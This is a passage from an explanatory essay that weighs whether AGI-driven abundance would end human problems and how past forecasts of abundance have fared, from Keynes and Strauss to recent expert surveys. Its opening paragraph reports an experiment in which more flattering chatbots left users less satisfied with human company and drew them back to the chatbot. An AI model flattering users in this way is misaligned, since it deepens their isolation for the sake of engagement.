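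Chatbots are already a less dramatic substitute for human company. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes an experiment that assigned people to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more flattering chatbots ended up less satisfied with meeting people face to face and were more likely to go back to the chatbot. Three weeks is a short time, but if the effect lasts, cheap artificial company could make loneliness worse even though each conversation feels pleasant.

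Goertzel worried in 2018 that abundance might fail without more compassion. People without compassion might not share the output, in which case premise 3 would fail. Or they might share it and still make each other miserable through bullying, cheating and neglect, none of which requires a shortage of goods. In Marienthal, the number of villagers who denounced their neighbours to the authorities rose each year as political life died away. Poverty probably contributed a good deal to that, but many rich families also have bitter quarrels.

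The remaining problems are partly psychological, since grief and envy are states of mind. But some also arise from how people treat each other. Therapy for a bullied child, for example, solves only part of the problem if the bullying continues.

### Removing suffering itself

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, David Pearce (2012) expects people to go far beyond treating disorders and rewrite their own genes with the help of narrow AI, meaning software for particular tasks rather than AGI. People tend to drift back to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events, which psychologists call the "hedonic treadmill". Pearce thinks gene editing could raise that usual level until unpleasant experience became "physically impossible". People's happiness would still vary, but even their worst moments would be good.

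If he is right, premise 5 fails because psychological problems would end, just as hunger would. His argument does not depend on AGI, but an AGI that could do all research, as premise 1 assumes, would end them sooner.

Some of the biology supports him. Certain mutations in the SCN9A gene remove the ability to feel pain. In 2019 doctors described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a different rare mutation. She feels almost no pain and scored zero on tests for anxiety and depression. She has lived an ordinary life as a teacher, wife and mother, but she has also burned herself many times and noticed only when she smelled her skin burning.

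Changing one gene can also have unwanted effects. Pearce gives the example of mice with extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning, which learned faster but were also more sensitive to pain. He admits that accidents and personal tragedies would probably happen, that most of the risks are unknown, and that proper trials in people would take decades.

Pain and fear are useful because they keep people away from danger, and Cameron's burns show what can happen without them. Pearce answers that a drop from great happiness to mild happiness could carry the same warning. This may work for many purposes, since people already give up one pleasure for a greater one. But a slightly smaller joy might not make anyone snatch a hand from a stove quickly enough, so some fast reflex would have to pull the hand away.

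Other critics doubt that contentment is worth having when it has nothing to do with how one's life is going. Robert Nozick asked readers in 1974 whether they would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked. He expected them to refuse because they want to do things, not merely seem to do them. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard later asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave, and about half chose to stay. Part of the reluctance Nozick expected may therefore be a preference for whatever life one already has. But about half chose to leave, so many people do seem to care about more than how they feel.

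Nozick's objection also applies less to Pearce's proposal than to the experience machine. A person with edited genes would still live among real people and could still fail an exam. The more serious worry is that she would put up with too much. Unhappiness makes people leave bad marriages and protest against bad governments. A government that could raise everyone's mood would have less reason to fix what they complained about, and people who felt wonderful might not notice what they had lost.

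These objections are much stronger against permanent bliss than against relief for people who wake up in despair every morning. A severely depressed person given the temperament of a cheerful neighbour would not lose anything the neighbour needs to judge a marriage or a government. If AGI achieved even that, it would remove much of the unhappiness that, according to premise 5, would remain. Grief would remain, and many people would want it to. A father might well refuse a pill that would stop him missing his dead daughter.

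### Disputes that would remain among contented people

Premise 5 also includes the claim that the remaining problems would be only psychological. One test is whether changing the sufferer's state of mind would fully solve the problem. It would for someone with a phobia of spiders, but an innocent man in prison would still be wrongly imprisoned even if a drug made him enjoy being there. Similarly, people who have lost their political power would still lack it even if they didn't mind.

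Tracing the remaining problems to somebody's mind is not enough to support the claim that they would be psychological. By that test, hunger is psychological too, since it would trouble nobody who did not want to eat. The claim is interesting only if it separates problems that treatment could cure from problems that need a fair decision, and some of the latter would remain at any level of wealth.

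Pearce's own proposal would cause a dispute that is not psychological. He wants to end suffering "throughout the living world", including that of prey animals. A conservationist may think that a wolf redesigned not to hunt is no longer a wolf. Both people can be happy, sane and rich and still disagree, because the same forests cannot be managed both ways. Disputes over the genes of future children would be similar, because the people most affected do not yet exist and cannot be consulted.

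Land raises questions of justice as well. If a family's ancestors lost a valley to an invading army, both the family and the present owners may have a claim to it. Robots can build each side a beautiful house somewhere else, but they cannot make a second valley with the same graves in it.

The machines could be the largest problem of this kind. Nobody knows whether an AI can have experiences. Shulman's modest version of abundance has 300 machine workers per person, or 2.4 trillion in total. If only one in a hundred of them could suffer, 24 billion minds, three times the human population, would be working without pay, and whether the output reached everyone would depend on whether "everyone" included them.

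Deciding what rights to give digital minds would also be difficult, and therapy for humans would not settle the question. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can copy itself far faster than people can have children. If every copy had a vote, whoever made the most copies could win an election. If every copy had a basic income, no fund would be large enough. But denying them votes and incomes might be a great injustice if they are conscious.

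Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues in his 2025 essay series *Better Futures* that even a free and peaceful world of plenty could fall far short of the best achievable one. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that if it survives, the future will be a tenth as good as it could be. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best possible. Removing every risk of extinction would raise it to 10 per cent, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent. On these illustrative numbers, the second gain is 36 times the first.

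He takes a figure as low as a tenth seriously because a single moral mistake can destroy much of a future's value. Ancient Athens with AGI could have given every citizen a villa and still kept slaves, and most citizens would have seen nothing wrong. People today may be making equally bad mistakes without knowing it, perhaps about animals or digital minds. Suppose a future's value depends on five such questions, and people get each one 60 per cent right. If the scores multiply, that future is worth only about 8 per cent as much as the best possible one.

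It is not clear that the scores on these questions should be multiplied. Multiplying makes sense when one failure ruins everything else, as slavery would in a society made up mostly of slaves. If the questions are more independent, it is better to average the scores, and the same future is then worth 60 per cent of the best one. Many people would accept that shortfall in exchange for an end to hunger, but they would also be accepting it on behalf of any animals or digital minds that bore the loss.

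## How forecasts of abundance have been assessed

People have been forecasting the end of scarcity for about a century, long enough to check how some of the forecasts turned out. Most predict what people will be able to produce, by when, and how life will change as a result. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

### Keynes's hundred years

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written with much of the world in depression, Keynes predicted that people in "progressive countries" would live four to eight times as well a century later. That requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He thought that, without major wars or a major increase in population, humanity would by then have solved its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, or be close to solving it. He expected people would still want a little work to keep them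 content, so he suggested sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

Keynes did not expect people to enjoy abundance straight away. Evolution and habit had made people strive, and he feared that losing the need to strive might cause a general "nervous breakdown". Humanity's permanent problem would then be how to live well with its free time. Keynes did not imagine a thinking machine, but this idea is closer to premise 5 than anything in Goertzel's writings.

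The income forecast came true even though the Second World War soon followed it and the world's population has since quadrupled. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) puts British output per head in 2011 at a little over five times its 1931 level. *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) shows that American output per head was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level.

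Working hours have not fallen to the predicted fifteen a week, or 780 a year. British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and still worked 1,840 in 2011. The American full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and about 39 in 1970, then stopped falling.

Between 1931 and 2011, British workers' incomes rose fivefold and their hours fell by about a quarter. If they had instead cut their hours to 780 a year, or 15 a week, and output had fallen in proportion, they would still have lived about twice as well in 2011 as in 1931.

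Economists disagree about why the working week has not shrunk as much as Keynes predicted. Friedman mainly blames inequality, arguing that most families kept working because they never received the income Keynes had in mind. The median American family's income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3 per cent a year over the next four decades, and the working week stopped shrinking at about the time the slowdown began.

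The theory that people work long hours mainly because their pay has stagnated fits the timing in America well, but it does not easily explain who works those hours. In 1974 British men with little education did more paid work than highly educated men. By 2014 the highly educated did slightly more, 332 minutes a day compared with 318. If stagnant pay were the main reason for long hours, better-paid men should have cut their hours most.

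Other economists think people wanted more things, because companies invented and advertised new products or because their neighbours had bought them. Higher pay also means that people give up more money for each hour they take off. Work became more pleasant too, as people moved from fields to offices. Friedman points out, though, that this move was well under way before the 1970s and cannot explain why hours suddenly stopped falling.

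Crafts's own explanation is retirement. A 20-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of it in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011. His lifetime hours free of paid work rose by 58 per cent, slightly more than the 53 per cent Crafts thinks Keynes would have predicted. Some of those hours went on housework, so leisure alone rose by less than Keynes would have expected. People who expect a long retirement have to save for it, which gives them a reason to work longer weeks beforehand. The extra leisure does not seem to have caused a breakdown. Britons aged 65 to 85 rate their life satisfaction at 7.7 or higher, above the ratings of adults at any younger age.

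If people kept working because they wanted more goods, AGI could supply those goods, but more output alone would not help people who kept working because others received the gains. Britain's income is five times what it was in 1931, but it still has food banks, so Keynes was only partly right that the economic problem would end, even in the countries he had in mind.

### Electricity too cheap to meter

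In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter" at home. Nuclear power has never come close to being that cheap, and its defenders have often replied that Strauss meant fusion, which the commission was then working on in secret.

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, Thomas Wellock reports finding no evidence in Strauss's papers that his prediction of electricity too cheap to meter referred to fusion. The suggestions that staff sent Strauss for the speech concerned ordinary fission reactors. When reporters asked him a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", he repeated the prediction and said the day might be close at hand. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. Strauss had also told the speech's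 audience that a serious government body should not make predictions. Wellock concludes that Strauss probably meant fission but was speaking only for himself.

The electricity industry immediately rejected the phrase. The president of one Ohio utility called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If uranium had been free, customers would still have had to pay for the power stations and the wires. It is the same mistake to expect bread to become almost free once robots run the bakery, since labour is only part of what bread costs to make.

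Strauss also predicted longer lives, fast and safe travel, and an end to great regional famines. The Atlantic Council (2018) gives him credit for much of this. That credit is deserved for longevity and travel, but less so for famine, since one of the worst famines in history began in China five years after his speech.

### Machines that can do any work

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the prediction to his 1965 book on automation, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old AI forecasts to their sources, dates it to 1960.

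The rest of the passage is more cautious. Simon thought people would keep an advantage in work in rough, irregular surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services. This has held up much better than his headline prediction. He also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He was right about what machines could do, but a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, forty years after his prediction.

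*Automation Anxiety* (2013) recounts that Simon expected average family income in America to reach $28,000 in 1966 dollars after the turn of the century. The actual figure, adjusted for consumer prices, was less than half that. The economist Robert Heilbroner, who reviewed Simon's book, objected on different grounds that the same growth rate would bring the average to $224,000 within a century. He thought people would stop wanting more by then or much sooner, but Americans have shown little sign of that so far.

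I. J. Good, who described the machine that would be humanity's last invention, guessed in 1962 that it would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his guess to 1994, give or take ten years. Many researchers at the time were less hopeful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. The largest group was right, since human-level AI had not arrived by 2022.

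### The forecasts for 2029, and the sceptics' misses

The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level by 2029. He extended the trend in computing power until a computer matched the brain, and assumed that software would catch up. He predicted that the singularity, when a laptop would be more intelligent than all of humanity, would come in 2045. Goertzel told Shapira in 2026 that he still accepts 2029 for AGI, though it could come as early as 2027 or as late as 2032. He also said he expects the singularity much sooner than Kurzweil does.

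In talks around 2007, Goertzel said people could build human-level AGI in ten years "if we really, really try". He now says humanity did not try. That may be true, but nobody can score a forecast if the forecaster can say its condition was not met.

With three years left, the 2029 forecast looks far more plausible than it did in 2005. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but when Epoch AI tested models on its own ordinary work, none met the standard it expects of employees. Goertzel thinks language models are still poor at creativity and long-term memory, and that they cannot keep learning after training as people do. The proofs of autumn 2026 make his view of their creativity look dated. If he is right about learning, though, a model would still be a poor replacement for someone who has spent ten years getting to know a factory.

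Sceptical forecasts have failed too, especially recent ones. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks scientists, economists and other experts for predictions through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 33 per cent of problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of problems from that test.

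*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter gave a chance of 81 per cent and another quarter only 30 per cent. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, about a year after the survey. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event that occurred as 1, so a lower score is better. The optimists score 0.19², or about 0.04, and the sceptics score 0.7², or 0.49, although one event cannot show which group is better at forecasting.

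Experts have also predicted some AI milestones too late and others too early, as a table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* shows. Researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but robots had not done so when the table was published.

| Forecast | What people or machines could do | Date | Social result |
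| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keynes, 1930: four to eight times the income by 2030 | Right | Right, and early | Wrong about hours, partly right about want |
| Strauss, 1954: electricity too cheap to meter | Right that reactors would work, wrong about the price | Missed | Right about longer lives, too hopeful about famine |
| Simon, 1960: machines able to do any human work | Partly right by 2026 | Missed by more than 40 years | Income much too high, lasting human advantages about right |
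| Kurzweil, 2005: human-level AI by 2029 | Partly right by 2026 | Open | Open |
| Goertzel, about 2007: AGI in ten years with enough effort | Partly right by 2026 | Impossible to score | Open |
| LEAP's median expert: 33 per cent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030 | Too low | About five years too late | None given |

### What so small a sample can show

Six forecasts cannot show how often predictions of abundance come true. People remember these six mostly because they were striking, and a dull forecast that was roughly right would not be on the list. Larger collections have a similar problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in one well-known set of AI predictions came from the field's founders, a close-knit group of futurists, and people a single interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Many old forecasts are also too vague to score.

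Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* uses a better sample. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked a research firm to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their science fiction, not for being right. The firm separated predictions about technology itself from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. The figures for the second group come from subtracting those for the first from the totals.

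| | Technology: correct out of those scored | Economy and culture: correct out of those scored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73 per cent) | 12 of 37 (32 per cent) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51 per cent) | 44 of 110 (40 per cent) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41 per cent) | 5 of 26 (19 per cent) |

All three were less accurate about the economy and culture than about technology. The samples are small, and the social predictions may have been harder, but Keynes also went wrong on social predictions. This is a reason to trust forecasts of what machines will do (premises 1 and 2) somewhat more than forecasts of who will benefit and how they will feel.

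Karnofsky thinks a success rate of about half on difficult questions is respectable. But that rate does not extend to predicting dates. Of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999, those for 2009 were true about as often as false, but those for 2019 were false almost three times as often as true. Karnofsky thinks Kurzweil will look broadly right but early if advanced AI transforms this century, and far off if it does not. Even if he is only early, the error would matter considerably to anyone planning to stop work in 2036.

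### What surveyed experts expect

Forecasts from large groups avoid some of the selection problem, though the answers depend heavily on the question. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 170 researchers gave even odds that by 2040 to 2050 machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They gave about a one in three chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. On average, they gave 24 per cent to an extremely good outcome and 18 per cent to an existential catastrophe.

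Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 AI researchers. Respondents gave even odds that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Their even-odds date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the two dates should be nearly the same. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the matter through.

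About two thirds of survey respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. But *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate of that chance was about 5 per cent. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely good outcome.

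The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how LEAP asked about AGI in April and May 2026. LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI had arrived, rather than estimating its arrival date directly.

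The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, so the chance probably reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave 2047 instead of 2050. Both groups are far more cautious than Goertzel, although their definition leaves out the physical work that premise 1 requires.

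Accurate short-term forecasts do not settle who is right about when human-level AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who made predictions about AI in 2025 were, taken together, about right on test scores and too low on AI companies' revenue. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how closely such scores relate to AI's ability to replace workers.

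LEAP's latest published survey, from June and July 2026, asked about abundance more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts for a world in which AI advances rapidly by 2030. The median expert expected annual growth in rich economies to be 5 per cent in 2050, up from about 2 per cent recently, and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10 per cent or more. The forecast for developing economies was close to 6 per cent, about the rate they achieved in the 2000s. American life expectancy was forecast to reach 95 by 2100, or 85 if AI advanced slowly.

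The same experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 even with rapid progress, down from 2.5 million in 2023. Doctors can already treat or prevent all three diseases, and many of the experts blamed the remaining deaths on poverty and weak health systems. They evidently do not expect AI to have ended material want by 2050.

Most groups of forecasters expected average life satisfaction to rise only slightly, from 5.44 in 2025 to 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advanced. If world income doubled by then, the relationship between income and life satisfaction across countries would suggest an average of nearly 5.9. Forecasters mostly pointed out that the average had hardly moved in the past, even during the pandemic. Some expected the rich to keep most of the gains, or people to lose their sense of purpose.

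Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5 per cent for every risk. For some, including inequality and unemployment and the centralisation of power, it stayed above 10 per cent even if governments and companies took practical precautions. These figures may be too high, since experts in AI risk are more likely than most people to take it seriously. But their concern about inequality and power bears on premise 3, which the advocates tend to pass over.

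### The case against the whole genre

Some critics think forecasts like these do harm whether or not they come true. In a 2007 paper on the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described arguments in which the writer proposes something merely possible in an "if" clause, then treats it in the "then" clause as settled and as something the reader must act on today. Nordmann was writing while people were debating Drexler's proposal and its sequels, and he thought ethical attention was too scarce to spend on such imagined futures.

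Musk's advice against saving rests on the prediction that robots will make everything plentiful by 2036, which would make saving pointless. People who stop saving are acting as if this were certain. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI arrives in time, a 50 per cent chance that it then makes goods cheap by 2036, and a 50 per cent chance that the goods then reach everyone. The chance of all three is 7.5 per cent.

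Nordmann's charge also applies to people who want to ban AGI because it might kill everyone. But it is often right to act now on an uncertain danger or benefit, as people do when they insure a house against fire. Governments can also adopt policies whose effects depend on what happens. A negative income tax, for example, would pay out more if wages collapsed and cost little extra if they did not. The premise is also less speculative than it was in 2007, because AI now does some of the work that forecasters once only imagined.

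Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, criticise the beliefs behind the forecasts. In a 2024 paper they argued that the race to build AGI grew out of a family of movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and longtermism, whose roots they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They fear that a small group is pursuing its own idea of utopia while other people suffer harms such as badly paid data work and biased software. They also argue on engineering grounds that nobody can specify a full set of tests for a machine meant to do everything, whereas developers can test a single-purpose system against its purpose.

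Goertzel's memories support part of this history. He told Shapira that in the 1990s the main place to discuss AGI online was the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. One friend he met there believed that every molecule of air should carry a barcode, and that people who could not pay should not breathe. Air is not scarce, so under such a scheme property rules would create want even though the resource is plentiful. But Goertzel found these views annoying and called himself a sort of anarcho-socialist. People with very different politics have wanted AGI, so it is hard to dismiss the idea as the product of one ideology.

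In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, argues that visions of superintelligence and space colonies benefit people who sell technology, because they present every problem as one that technology can solve. They also promise an escape from ordinary limits, which makes endless growth and great private power look like a public service. His argument is strongest when a promised future becomes an excuse to do nothing now. The world could already afford to bring everyone up to a basic standard of living, but a politician who expects AGI to end poverty in ten years has one more reason not to fund that effort.

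In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object to growth itself. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which holds that rich countries should aim for well-being within ecological limits rather than a larger GDP. They say humanity has already crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are estimated safe limits on damage to things such as the climate and fresh water. If AI made production more efficient, they argue, people would use much of the saving to produce more, an effect called rebound, so radical abundance could end in ecological collapse. They propose legal caps on energy and material use, and want AI developed as a tool under democratic control.

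Critics of growth are right about the arithmetic of rebound. If output rises tenfold, the resources used per unit must fall by 90 per cent to keep total use constant. They are less convincing when they argue that, because renewable energy is already cheaper than fossil fuels, the barriers to stopping climate change are social and not technical. Renewable energy became cheaper largely because engineers improved it. The critics' goal is also closer to that of the advocates of abundance than it first appears, since they want everyone to have enough, which is all that ending material want requires. They object to an economy that keeps growing after that point, but a cap on energy use would leave room for a good deal of abundance if the energy were clean.

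### A modest optimism

The philosopher John Danaher addressed several of these criticisms, including that people get used to every improvement and that growth is unsustainable, in a 2022 paper on techno-optimism, the view that technology plays a key part in making good prevail over bad. He concluded that strong forms of the view are indefensible but that a modest one may be defensible. On the modest view, technology can lead to a good future if people work to steer it there, including by building the right institutions. A modest optimist about AGI could accept nearly everything O'Neill and colleagues say about ownership and still support developing it.

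This reply answers Becker's objection better than that of Gebru and Torres, who doubt that the people now building AGI would let anyone else direct it. Accepting it also means giving up the promise that abundance will arrive by itself, which is what makes the boldest forecasts attractive.

Danaher's defence leaves the question of motives open. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) catalogue arguments for doubting that AI is dangerous, and say they cannot judge in good faith whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda. Optimists deserve the same treatment. Neither a company head's profit from promising abundance nor a critic's dislike of him settles which of them is right. Motives matter more when nobody can check a claim. Anthropic had an obvious interest in announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shortly after its stock market listing, but a computer could check every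 step. Nobody can check a forecast for 2036 in that way, so the forecaster's interests are a fair reason to give his word less weight and examine his argument more closely.
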